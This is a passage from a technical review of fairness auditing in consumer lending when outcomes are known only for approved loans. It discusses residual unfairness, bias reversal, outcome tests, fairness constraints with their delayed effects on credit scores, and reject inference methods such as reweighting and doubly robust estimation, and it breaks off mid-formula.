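An audit of approved loans can miss unfair rejections even when rejection is ignorable, meaning that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay. The lender can then estimate each applicant's chance of repaying from approved loans, but equal opportunity also depends on how many creditworthy applicants have each set of features, which approved loans alone don't show. A lender that kept its rejected applications could correct for this by reweighting its approved loans, provided it had approved at least a few applicants with each set of features.

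Kallus and Zhou illustrate the problem with 100,000 simulated loan applicants, half of them in an underprivileged group that has fewer bank accounts and more missed payments on average. The old lender approved applicants at random, with a higher probability for those more likely to repay, and the new lender has the correct score. Kallus and Zhou then set cut-offs that equalized approval rates among past borrowers who repaid. At every common rate between 58% and 95%, creditworthy applicants in the underprivileged group were less likely to get a loan than those in the other group. For any cut-off in the other group, the matching cut-off for the underprivileged group was higher than it would have been if set using data on the full population.

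Under Kallus and Zhou's formulas, the old lender in this simulation approved each applicant, in either group, with a probability equal to that applicant's probability of repaying, so it wasn't prejudiced in the usual sense. Creditworthy people in the underprivileged group had lower scores, so the lender rejected more of them. The example shows that residual unfairness, which Kallus and Zhou present as a legacy of prejudice, can also arise when a lender applies the same standard to two groups with different records.

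They find a similar pattern in real data from New York's stop-and-frisk program, in which police stopped and searched people on the street. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it so that it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the police records. When they reweighted the records to resemble the city's population, the estimated rate stayed at 11% for white people but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. These figures depend on the strong assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resembled everyone else in the other recorded features.

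### When the error runs the other way

An audit of past loans can also understate how well a model treats the disadvantaged group. Kallus and Zhou use an older dataset of credit card customers to show how easily the direction of this error can change. They treated the accepted customers, whose outcomes were known, as the full population and then hid some of them. When they hid the 10% with the lowest incomes, cut-offs adjusted on the remaining customers disadvantaged people below the median age of about 32. When they instead hid the 10% with the lowest income per dependent, the cut-offs disadvantaged older people, who tended to have larger households.

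In one case, the audit is accurate despite blatant discrimination. If a lender picks borrowers at random within each group, approving 80% of group A and 10% of group B, the borrowers in each group have the same mix of scores as that group's applicants. Kallus and Zhou prove that, assuming ignorable rejection, a new model's equal opportunity gap on those loans then equals its gap among all applicants. The small group B sample will make the estimate noisy, but more loans would fix that. Uneven selection within a group biases the audit, but a low approval rate alone doesn't.

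If loan officers used information that isn't in the application file, their prejudice can make a model trained on the loans they approved favor the group they were prejudiced against. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) calls this "bias reversal". Suppose loan officers meet self-employed applicants from two groups, all with identical files. In both groups, half have a 95% chance of repaying and half have an 85% chance, and the officers can tell which is which. They approve everyone in group A but, out of prejudice, only the safer half of group B. A model trained on the resulting loans will predict a 90% repayment rate for group A and 95% for group B. With a cut-off of 92%, it would reject the applicants in group A and approve those in group B, although the two groups are equally creditworthy.

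Rambachan and Roth prove that under these conditions, the more prejudiced the officers were against a group, the more favorable the model's predictions are for that group. The predictions also become less accurate. The result holds when a lender trains the model to predict repayment among approved applicants. If the lender instead trains it to predict the officers' decisions, or counts every refused applicant as a default, the model reproduces the officers' prejudice. The direction of the effect is uncertain if the model cannot use group membership, as lending law may require, because it then depends on how well other features reveal the group.

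So an auditor who knows only that past decisions were biased can't tell which way the audit will err. The direction of the error depends on what the decision-makers knew, whether that information is in the file, and how the lender used the resulting data.

### What repayment rates among borrowers can show

Economists have long used approved loans to look for discrimination in another way. Gary Becker argued that if a lender holds one group to a higher standard, its members who get loans should be unusually safe borrowers and repay more often. This comparison, called an outcome test, needs no data on refused applicants, and its results vary by lender.

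The outcome test can mislead because repayment rates can differ between groups even when the lender holds them to the same standard. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a lender that approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group 71% of borrowers repay, and in the other 64% do, because the first group has more applicants far above the cut-off. The outcome test would wrongly suggest that the lender had been stricter with the first group. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality, meaning that an average over all borrowers is a poor guide to the marginal ones, who barely got a loan.

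Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, try to solve infra-marginality by estimating the cut-offs and the spread of risk in each group together. Gaebler and Goel object that these estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the statistical model, and that the data alone can't determine them. They propose a simpler test, which finds discrimination against a group only if the lender approves its applicants less often and its borrowers repay more often.

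If a lender uses one cut-off for everybody, the group that is generally more creditworthy will have both a higher approval rate and a higher repayment rate among its approved borrowers. A lower approval rate combined with a higher repayment rate therefore points to a stricter cut-off for group B. In the worked example, the lender approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and the repayment rates are 90% for group A and 95% for group B. An auditor using only figures the lender can see would therefore have evidence that the lender had been stricter with group B.

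The proof requires that group B's share of applicants either only rises or only falls as the chance of repayment rises. This tends to hold when creditworthy applicants are about equally hard to identify in each group. When it doesn't hold, the test can give the wrong answer. In another of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a lender applies the same 50% cut-off to both groups, but its estimates are more spread out in one of them. It approves 38% of that group, of whom 67% repay, and 50% of the other, of whom 62% repay, so the test wrongly finds discrimination.

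Gaebler and Goel checked the condition in four settings, including applications to an online lending platform, and found that it held approximately. But they point out that they could see repayment only for people who received loans, so their estimates of risk for everyone else are approximate. The test also assumes that decision-makers correctly estimate each applicant's chance of repaying from the information they have. A lender that trains its model only on approved loans may fail to do this.

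Even when the test works, it detects differences in cut-offs, so a lender can pass it while falling far short of equal opportunity. Suppose a lender approves applicants only if their estimated chance of repaying is at least 90%, and most people in group B who would repay have an estimated chance of 85%. The lender applies the same cut-off to everyone but rejects most of the people in group B who would have repaid. Whether that is unfair depends partly on values, and Becker's definition of discrimination and the equal opportunity measure lead to different answers.

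Another approach is to look at marginal borrowers. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues) used the near-random assignment of applicants to loan examiners to estimate how profitable a lender's marginal applicants were. It found significant bias against immigrants and older applicants when profit was measured over the long run, but none on the short-term measure the firm used to assess its examiners, which suggests that the examiners were responding to their incentives. This method avoids the problem of infra-marginality, but it relies on different examiners treating similar applicants differently, which doesn't happen when one program applies a strict cut-off.

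### An audit of an American online lender

For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) had unusually good access to data from a large US online platform that approves and prices unsecured personal loans with no human involvement. Their main analysis covers 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, with every payment the borrowers made and every feature in the platform's risk model. They also had 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including refused ones.

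The platform had no record of anyone's race or gender, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses and gender from first names. It couldn't assign a race to about 15% of the borrowers or a gender to 17%. Coots and colleagues cite evidence that estimated labels can make racial disparities look smaller than they are.

They compared profit instead of repayment rates. A lender that charges each borrower according to risk should earn about the same return on safe and risky borrowers, so a group with an unusually low return was probably charged too little for its risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Black borrowers paid slightly higher average interest rates than white borrowers (20.2% compared with 19.4%), but they also defaulted more often (13.4% compared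 with 10.7%).

A cautious lender's willingness to accept lower returns on safer borrowers can't explain these gaps, because Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, and the platform had set relatively high target returns for both. Coots and colleagues also considered whether some groups were better at shopping around. They estimated what the gaps would have been if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for, and similar gaps remained.

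The most likely cause was errors in the risk estimates. The platform withheld its own score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same features, leaving out race and gender. Their model underestimated the risk that Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated the risk for women. The platform's own pricing was consistent with these errors, since at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

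This is good evidence that, relative to their risk, the Black borrowers in the sample got favorable prices and the women got unfavorable ones. It doesn't show that the platform was generous in approving Black applicants. Coots and colleagues illustrate this limit with a lender that rejects some minority applicants at random and offers everyone else fair terms. Its returns would be equal across groups, so the profit test would miss the unfair rejections.

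The errors in the risk estimates may also differ between approved and refused applicants. A model could underestimate risk for the Black applicants it approves, who might be mostly salaried, and overestimate it for self-employed Black applicants, whom it refuses. The loan records would contain only the first error. Funded loans also do not represent everyone the platform approved, since only 14.7% of approved applicants in the later set of applications accepted their offer.

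The abstract of an earlier version, *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025), concluded more broadly that men and Black "applicants" had benefited from favorable "lending decisions". The later text refers to borrowers and pricing, which are all the profit comparison covers.

Coots and colleagues make one estimate about approvals. They predict that if the platform added race and gender to its risk model, which US law forbids, the approval rate would fall by about three percentage points for Black applicants and rise by about 1.5 points for women. But this prediction is an extrapolation for applicants unlike any past borrower.

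## The view that fairness constraints correct the problem over time

Some researchers think a fairness constraint can both protect a group and make a lender's decisions more accurate if the lender's records make the group look less creditworthy than it is. Approving more of the group's applicants would supply some of the missing repayment data, and borrowers who repaid these extra loans would have better credit the next time they applied.

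### How equal opportunity can correct biased records

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that an equal opportunity constraint, which requires the same approval rate in each group for applicants who would repay, can lead a lender to the most accurate rule even when its records are badly distorted. They study two kinds of distortion, which can occur together and affect only the records of a disadvantaged group B. In "under-representation bias", each member of group B who repaid has a fixed chance of being missing from the records. In "labeling bias", each has a fixed chance of being recorded as a defaulter.

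In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, half with strong files and half with weak ones. Of the applicants with strong files, 80% would repay, compared with 20% of those with weak files. What counts as a strong file may differ between the groups, so the lender can't apply what it learns about group A to group B. The most accurate rule approves applicants with strong files and refuses those with weak ones.

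Now four-fifths of group B's repayers drop out of the records at random. That leaves 80 repayers and 100 defaulters with strong files, and 20 repayers and 400 defaulters with weak files. A program that minimizes mistakes on these records will refuse everyone in group B, because even the strong files now belong mostly to defaulters.

An equal opportunity constraint prevents this. If the lender refused everyone in group B, it would approve none of that group's repayers, so it would have to refuse everyone in group A too, including the 500 repayers in its records. That would make 600 mistakes on the records, compared with 320 for the best rule. The best rule also satisfies the constraint, since it approves 80% of the recorded repayers in each group (400 of 500 in group A and 80 of 100 in group B), and random losses don't change that percentage.

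Let *r* be group B's share of applicants, *η* the best rule's error rate, and *β* the chance that a repayer in group B stays in the records. With under-representation alone, the constraint recovers the best rule if

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*((1 − *η*)*β* − *η*) > 0

The first term is what the lender would lose by refusing the strong files in group A, and the second is what it would appear to lose in group B. In the example, *r* is 0.5 and both *η* and *β* are 0.2, so the total is 0.28. Blum and Stangl give a longer pair of conditions for the two distortions combined. These conditions hold however severe the distortion if group B makes up at most a third of applicants and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

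The theorem also assumes that the groups are alike in ways that real groups often aren't. The best rule must approve the same share of each group and be wrong equally often in each, with its errors spread evenly. Together, these conditions imply that the two groups would repay at the same rate. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and that approving someone who defaults is as bad as rejecting someone who would have repaid. The first mistake is much worse for a lender that loses $4,500 on a default and earns $500 on a repaid loan.

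Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested the idea on simulated data. They used a stricter constraint called equalized odds, which also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. Even simple regression models needed a lot of data to recover from under-representation. On smaller datasets with little or moderate bias, the constrained model did no better than an unconstrained one. If the groups' true repayment rates differed, or if one group's labels were noisier, the most accurate rule violated the constraint, so the constrained model could not have learned that rule from any amount of data.

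### Why a lender's records are different

Blum and Stangl describe under-representation as related to selective labels, but in their model, whether someone drops out of the records depends on whether she repaid and not on what is in her file, whereas a lender selects people by their files. If rejection is ignorable, approved applicants repay at the same rate as rejected applicants with the same files would, so 80% of the strong files in group B's records would still belong to repayers. The constraint would have no distortion of that kind to correct, but the records would be missing whole types of applicant.

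In that situation, an equal opportunity constraint can make things worse. Suppose the past lender approved everyone in group A but only applicants with strong files in group B. Group B's records now contain 400 repayers and 100 defaulters. The most accurate rule approves 100% of group B's recorded repayers but only 80% of group A's, so it fails the constraint. Refusing one in five of the strong applicants in group B meets the constraint with the fewest added mistakes, 60. Approving all of group A's weak files would also meet it but would add 300. Under the constraint, group B therefore gets 100 fewer loans, and the true approval rate among its creditworthy applicants falls from 80% to 64%.

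If the past lender had instead approved only strong files in both groups, the best rule would score 100% for each group and the constraint would have no effect. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that the lender's current rule always has a measured gap of zero on approved-only data, so the constraint has no effect on that rule either.

Some lenders could come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. If loan officers refused a share of group B at random and the lender recorded every refusal as a default, its data would match the labeling bias model exactly. Under-representation might arise if the people in group B most likely to repay tended to borrow elsewhere. But these are special cases, and Sharma and Deshpande acknowledge that such simple models can't faithfully represent the biases in real data.

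### Equal approval rates for all applicants

Demographic parity avoids the missing outcomes altogether. It depends only on approval rates, so a lender can apply it to everyone who applies.

This also changes Blum and Stangl's conclusion that demographic parity fails to recover the best rule, because they check it on the distorted records. In the first example, the best rule approves 500 of the 1,000 people in group A's records but only 180 of the 600 left in group B's. A lender that has kept all its applications can check demographic parity on those instead, and there the best rule approves exactly half of each group. The best rule then satisfies demographic parity and refusing all of group B violates it, as with equal opportunity.

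That works because the two groups are equally creditworthy. When they aren't, parity makes the lender accept worse risks in one group than in the other. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, work out how a profit-maximizing bank would choose the shared approval rate. The bank raises the rate until the loss on the next applicant in one group equals the gain on the next applicant in the other, weighted by group size.

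If group B makes up 18% of applicants to the lender that breaks even at a 90% chance of repayment, the lender might set a cut-off of 82% for group B, where the marginal loan loses $400 on average, and just under 92% for group A, where the marginal loan earns about $88. Group A has about four and a half times as many applicants, so these losses and gains balance. Group B's cut-off would move further from 90% if the group were smaller.

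A lender can also reach parity by refusing more people. The lender in the earlier worked example approved 600 people in group A and 300 in group B. It could equalize the rates by cutting group A's approvals to 300, but then group B would get no new loans and the lender would get no new data. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, by Valdrighi and colleagues, distinguishes "egalitarian" fairness, which aims to close the gap between groups, from "Rawlsian" fairness, which aims to improve the position of the worse-off group. In the paper's model, the Rawlsian version never lowers either group's approval rate.

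Requiring parity may also weaken a lender's incentive to improve its model. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes 2022 research showing that requiring equal impact can leave everyone worse off, including the protected group, because firms gain less from investing in accuracy.

### What a lender learns from the extra loans

When a constraint does raise approvals in group B, the lender sees repayments it would otherwise have missed. The lender in the earlier example refuses florists because it thinks 87% of them would repay, when 94% would. If a constraint lowered their cut-off to 85%, the lender would approve florists and see about 94% of them repay, and its next model would rate them more accurately.

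Economists have made a similar argument about hiring. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models firms that have too little data on minority workers to estimate their skill accurately. The firms tend to hire from the majority, so the shortage of data persists. Komiyama and Noda call this "perpetual underestimation" and show that it can be inefficient as well as unfair. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey, attributes the underestimation to short-sighted firms, since hiring a minority worker produces information that also benefits later employers.

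Komiyama and Noda propose temporary affirmative action. They study the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate, and find that in their model, ending the rule at the right point resolves the discrimination without lowering overall welfare. A lender following this advice would drop the constraint once it had enough data on group B.

A fairness constraint is an imprecise way to gather data, though, because the lender still decides whom to approve. Suppose a lender has refused 200 salaried applicants in group B, whom it estimates have an 88% chance of repaying, and 500 self-employed applicants in the same group, whom it estimates have a 70% chance. If the constraint requires 150 more approvals from group B, the lender will choose salaried applicants. It will still have no repayment records for the self-employed, so it won't find out even if 92% of them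 would have repaid.

Lenders also learn little about people far below the old cut-off by approving more people just below it. A lender that lowers group B's cut-off from a credit score of 700 to 660 finds out how people between those scores repay. If they repay well, the next model may raise its estimates for people just under 660, and the cut-off could move down in steps. But once the groups' approval rates match, the constraint no longer requires a lower cut-off. After that, the lender will lower it only if its model predicts that doing so will be profitable. In *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), a simulated lender met an equal opportunity constraint early on and from then on behaved like one that only sought profit.

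The people the lender has misjudged also may not belong to the group the constraint protects. If the lender has misjudged florists, and florists are spread evenly across groups A and B, equalizing the two groups' approval rates won't necessarily lead it to approve more of them.

### When extra loans lower credit scores

The last part of the case for constraints concerns the applicant loop, in which a loan can raise or lower the borrower's credit score. Liu and colleagues modeled whether scores rise or fall overall when a constraint increases lending.

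In their model, everyone has a credit score, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. A borrower's score rises by *c*₊ if she repays and falls by *c*₋ if she defaults. If her chance of repaying is *ρ*, the expected change is

Δ = *c*₊*ρ* − *c*₋(1 − *ρ*)

The scores of refused applicants stay the same on average. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues set the gain for repaying at 75 points and the loss for defaulting at 150, so a loan raises the borrower's expected score only if she has more than a two-thirds chance of repaying.

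The model calculates a group's average change by adding up the expected changes for everyone approved and dividing by the size of the whole group, including the people refused. Liu and colleagues plot this average against the group's approval rate and call the result the "outcome curve". The table shows an invented group in which the bank approves one-fifth at a time, starting with the lowest-risk applicants.

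| Share of group approved | Repayment rate in the last fifth approved | Expected score change in that fifth | Average change across the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +18.75 | +14.25 |
| 60% | 60% | −15 | +11.25 |
| 80% | 40% | −60 | −0.75 |
| 100% | 20% | −105 | −21.75 |

The curve rises at first because the safest applicants gain from borrowing. It peaks at 40%, where the next applicants have less than a two-thirds chance of repaying, and crosses zero at about 79%. Liu and colleagues describe the group as improving where the average change is positive, stagnating where it is zero and declining where it is negative.

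Liu and colleagues also compare each result with what a bank that only maximized profit would have done. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, so it would approve only the top fifth of this group, for an average gain of 10.5 points. A constraint that raised the approval rate to 40% would improve on that. Above about 61%, the group would gain less than without the constraint, which they call "relative harm", and above 79% its average score would fall, which they call "active harm".

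In the model, a bank that maximizes profit never causes active harm if the chance of repayment it needs to break even is higher than the chance above which a borrower's score is expected to rise. Here those chances are 80% and 67%. A fairness constraint can cause improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the groups. Decline is more likely when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then stays close to the approval rate that earns it the most from the larger group.

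Equal opportunity can also cause relative harm by reducing lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose a profit-maximizing bank approves 240 of the 300 people in group B who would repay (80%) and 600 of the 800 in group A who would repay (75%). Group B gets far fewer loans overall, but its creditworthy members are approved at a higher rate, so equalizing the rates means lending less to group B. This can happen when a disadvantaged group is sharply divided between strong and weak applicants.

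Liu and colleagues then applied the model to a 2003 sample of 301,536 American credit scores, with a population 82% white and 18% Black. They counted a person as defaulting if she fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black applicants, while equal opportunity raised it by about as much as profit maximization did. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered the average. A bank facing that higher ratio lends more cautiously to everyone, so matching the white approval rate means approving a smaller share of Black applicants than it would at the lower ratio.

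The lender in this report's examples, which loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, is closer to the second bank. But the data are old, and Liu and colleagues chose the 75-point gain for repayment and the 150-point loss for default themselves. With a smaller loss for default, the curve would peak at a higher approval rate.

### Replies from the case for constraints

The outcome curve gives some support to a mild constraint. If the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to profit than the borrower needs for their score to rise on average, the curve is still rising at the point where a profit-maximizing bank stops lending, so the first few extra loans raise the group's average score. The damage comes from requiring strict equality between very different groups. A bank could instead face a penalty for unequal approval rates, and Liu and colleagues show that as the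 penalty grows, the bank's policy moves gradually from profit maximization to the full constraint.

Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether the lender could gain as well. They adapt Liu and colleagues' model and judge each policy on the population it produces. The bank in the table breaks even on a loan to a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying, but her score rises by 30 points on average, so she is likely to be a better risk when she returns. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a Rawlsian lender can give fairness too little weight, in the sense that more weight would have produced both a fairer result and a lower loss. This holds if lending to disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than refusing them would. For an egalitarian lender, the result also requires that the lender gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the other.

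On FICO credit scores, when refusals cost the lender nothing, small weights on fairness were worse than some larger weight for the lender, for fairness, or for both. But a change that helps the lender doesn't always help applicants. If the lender's loss depends on accuracy, the loss can fall because applicants have become less creditworthy, since people who clearly can't repay are easy to judge correctly.

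Supporters of constraints can also point out that the delayed-impact model covers only one round of lending. Liu and colleagues chose this because people usually redesign a decision system after some time, and because broader economic changes may matter more over longer periods. The model can run for more rounds, and the later ones could help or hurt. In the 60% row of the table, for example, borrowers lose 15 points on average, but 60 of every 100 gain 75 points and may qualify for ordinary loans next time. The other 40 lose 150 points and may find it harder to borrow at all. The average doesn't show this split, and Liu and colleagues leave individual outcomes to later work.

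Assuming that refusal does no harm also makes cautious lending look better. If refused applicants turned to worse lenders and their credit scores fell by 20 points on average, people with a 60% chance of repaying would be better off with the loan, which would lower their scores by an average of 15 points. Liu and colleagues show how to add such an effect to the model.

Their analysis of measurement error is the part most relevant to selective labels. A bank that underestimates a disadvantaged group lends it too little, so a constraint has more room to help. If the bank in the table underestimated everyone's chance of repaying by 15 percentage points, it would place even the best fifth below its 80% break-even point and lend to nobody. A constraint that got it to approve 40% of the group would then raise the average score by 14.25 points. But data from approved applicants alone can also make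 a lender too optimistic about people it has never lent to, as in the simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues. Such a lender may already be making too many bad loans, and a constraint could add to them.

Another response is to aim directly for better outcomes instead of equal rates. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the approval rate that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score, within a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) developed an algorithm to limit long-term harm. It keeps the chance of returning a rule that is unfair in the long term below a tolerance the user sets, such as 5%.

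To improve applicants' outcomes, a lender has to know how a loan would affect the people it now refuses. It could follow their later scores through a credit bureau, but those would show what happened without the loan. Liu and colleagues assume the bank in their model knows the true chance of repayment at every score, but a lender that sees outcomes only for approved applicants can't calculate the outcome curve below its old cut-off. It therefore doesn't know at what approval rate extra lending would start to harm group B.

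## The view that rejected applicants' outcomes can be inferred

A lender that rejects an applicant still knows her income, debts and credit history from her application, but never learns whether she would have repaid. Supporters of reject inference want lenders to use this information to estimate the missing outcomes, and then train models and check fairness on everyone who applied. If the estimates are good, a lender can find its mistaken rejections without making any loan that looks unprofitable.

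Writing for Women's World Banking, an organization that promotes women's access to finance, Mirpourian (2024) makes the practical case for reject inference in *Tackling Credit Fairness and Missed Business Opportunities with Reject Inference*. The lenders Mirpourian worked with often resisted changing how they assess credit, but a lender can add reject inference to the end of its existing process to look for applicants it refused by mistake. Mirpourian argues that this also counters a feedback loop in which a wrongful refusal damages someone's credit history and makes later refusals more likely.

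One method Mirpourian recommends is matching, in which the lender estimates each applicant's chance of approval from her file and compares refused applicants with approved ones who had about the same chance. If a refused woman had a 70% chance of approval, and nearly all the approved applicants with a similar chance repaid, her refusal was probably a mistake. This works only if rejection is ignorable and approved and refused applicants overlap. Most other methods of reject inference also need these conditions, or replace them with others that are equally hard to check.

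### Extrapolation, fuzzy augmentation and parceling

The simplest method is extrapolation. The lender fits a model to its approved loans, applies it to refused applicants and treats the predictions as their outcomes. A refused florist with a predicted 87% chance of repaying counts as 0.87 of a repaid loan. This method assumes that rejection is ignorable. For applicants unlike any past borrower, it also assumes that the model stays accurate outside the range of the approved loans.

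Extrapolation also gives the lender a way to measure equal opportunity. If *m*(*x*) is the predicted chance of repayment for someone with features *x*, then

approval rate among creditworthy applicants ≈ (sum of *m*(*x*) over applicants the rule approves) / (sum of *m*(*x*) over all applicants)

Suppose a group has ten applicants with a 90% chance of repaying, all approved, and ten with a 60% chance, all refused. The group contains about 15 creditworthy people, nine of whom got a loan, so the approval rate among creditworthy people is 60%.

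To train a new model on these estimates, the lender has to turn them into records. With fuzzy augmentation, the lender enters each refused applicant twice, once as a repaid loan and once as a default. The florist's repaid record would have a weight of 0.87 and her default record a weight of 0.13. With a cruder method, hard cut-off augmentation, the lender enters her once, as a repaid loan if her predicted chance of repaying is above some level and as a default otherwise.

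Fuzzy augmentation can add thousands of records without adding any information. If a lender fits an ordinary logistic regression to its approved loans, uses it to fill in the refused applicants' outcomes and then fits the same regression to everyone, it gets the original model back, because the new outcomes match that model's predictions exactly. Kozodoi and colleagues avoid this by labelling refused applicants with a simple logistic regression, which can extrapolate beyond the feature values in the approved loans, and training the lender's scoring model with a different algorithm. They also label only the applicants with the most confident predictions, and add more defaults than repaid loans.

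Parceling relies on the analyst's judgment. As *RMT-Net* (2022) describes it, the lender groups applicants into bands by score, and the analyst adjusts the default rate in each band. Suppose 10% of the borrowers in one band defaulted, and the lender rejected 200 applicants in the same band. If the analyst thinks rejected applicants are 1.5 times as likely to default, the lender picks 30 of the 200 (15%) at random and records them as defaults. It records the other 170 as repaid and fits a new model to all applicants.

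The adjustment allows for loan officers having seen warning signs that aren't in the file, so parceling doesn't need to assume that rejection is ignorable. But the analyst has to know how much riskier the refused applicants are, and the approved loans don't show this. Ehrhardt and colleagues tested parceling and a method that reweights approved loans by score band. Neither ranked applicants significantly better or worse than a model trained on approved loans alone.

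Other evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Towards a Better Microcredit Decision* (2022) cites one study in which extrapolation significantly improved a model and another in which fuzzy augmentation did better than the alternatives. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) found little evidence in earlier research that the traditional techniques improve credit models, and *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls their practical benefit questionable.

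The economist James Heckman proposed estimating the effect of unrecorded information by modeling approval and repayment together and measuring how strongly the unrecorded influences on the two are related. His method assumes that those influences follow a particular statistical distribution. It also works best when something affects approval but not repayment, such as the random assignment of applicants to strict or lenient loan officers. One study cited in *Towards a Better Microcredit Decision* found only a small gain from the method.

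*Reject Inference and Sample Selection*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains why no technique can avoid such assumptions. David Hand and William Henley showed in 1997 that data on approved loans alone can't determine how refused applicants would have repaid. A model's predictions for refused applicants can look plausible and still be wrong by any amount. A lender therefore needs either an assumption or new data, and the assumption may be hard to notice once software has filled in the outcomes.

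### Weighting approved loans

Inverse-probability weighting doesn't predict anyone's outcome. It is the reweighting described earlier, in which loans to rarely approved types of borrower count for more. The weight is

*w*(*x*, *g*) = 1 / P(*D* = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*)

Kallus and Zhou use these weights to correct the kind of fairness audit that misses residual unfairness. Let *M* be 1 if a new model would approve someone and 0 if it would refuse them. The corrected approval rate among creditworthy members of a group is

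sum of *w* × *M* / sum of *w*

where both sums cover past borrowers in that group who repaid.

In an earlier example, a new model approved salaried applicants and refused the self-employed. Suppose the old lender had approved 90% of salaried applicants in group B and 10% of the self-employed, and that 405 salaried and 45 self-employed borrowers repaid. Without weights, the new model approves 405 of these 450 borrowers, or 90%. With weights, the 405 salaried borrowers represent 450 people, and the 45 self-employed borrowers also represent 450. The corrected rate is the true one, 450 out of 900, or 50%.

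Kallus and Zhou tried this on their simulated loan applicants. Weighting lowered the cut-offs that had been too harsh on the underprivileged group.

Weighting needs ignorable rejection, overlap and accurate estimates of the old approval probabilities. The textbook chapter illustrates a failure of the first condition with 8,000 simulated applicants whose lender relied on signals missing from the file. Approved applicants defaulted more often than all applicants with the same recorded feature, and no weighting by that feature could remove the difference. Kallus and Zhou point out that applicants' choices can also make the condition fail, even when the lender decides only on the file. If people with good prospects take offers from other lenders, those who stay may be worse risks than their files suggest.

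Weighting is also imprecise when approvals are rare. If a lender approved ten out of 1,000 similar applicants, each loan represents 100 applicants, and one extra default lowers the estimated repayment rate by ten percentage points. Analysts often cap the weights to limit this problem. Kallus and Zhou, for example, capped them at ten in their study of police stops. A cap makes the estimate steadier, but it gives too little weight to the kinds of applicants the lender rarely approved.

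### Doubly robust estimation

A lender can combine extrapolation with weighting, so that it gets the right answer if either of the two models it uses is right. For each applicant, the textbook chapter gives the estimate

*m*(*x*) + (*D* / *π*(*x*)) × (*Y* − *m*(*x*))

where *m*(*x*) is the predicted chance of repayment and *π*(*x*) is the estimated chance of approval. For a refused applicant, *D* is 0 and only the prediction remains. For an approved applicant, the lender adds the error in the prediction, multiplied by the applicant's weight. It then averages over everyone.

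Suppose 1,000 self-employed people applied, the lender approved 100 at random, and 90 of those repaid. The prediction model wrongly gives all 1,000 an 80% chance of repaying, which implies 800 repaid loans. Each of the 90 borrowers who repaid did better than predicted by 0.2, and each of the ten who defaulted did worse by 0.8. Because one in ten applicants was approved, each error gets a weight of ten, so the errors add 180 and subtract 80. This raises the total to 900 and the estimated repayment rate to the correct 90%.

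If the lender had predicted 90% but wrongly believed it had approved 20% of these people, its prediction errors would have canceled out and the estimate would still have been 90%. If both the prediction and the approval rate had been wrong, the estimate would have been 85%. The method is called "doubly robust" because it still works when one of the two models is wrong. It doesn't correct for non-ignorable rejection, which would make the approved loans a misleading guide to the errors among refused applicants. It also needs overlap, because the formula divides by the chance of approval.

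### Repeated imputation

Expectation-maximization fits a model to incomplete data by filling in the missing values with the model's predictions, refitting the model to the completed data, and repeating both steps until the results stabilize. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) developed a version for medicine, where hospital records may list patients as healthy because no doctor tested them. A lender creates the same problem if it records every applicant it rejected as a defaulter.

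In lending terms, their procedure would work like this:

1. Fit a repayment model to the approved loans.
2. Fit a second model that estimates each applicant's chance of approval from her features and group.
3. Keep the real outcomes for approved applicants, and give each refused applicant a "pseudo-label" equal to her predicted chance of repaying.
4. Refit the repayment model to all applicants, with an added penalty, and go back to step 3 until the predictions stop changing.

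For a refused applicant with pseudo-label *q* and approval chance *a*, step 4 looks for the new prediction *p* that minimizes

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*) − *q* log(1 − *ap*)

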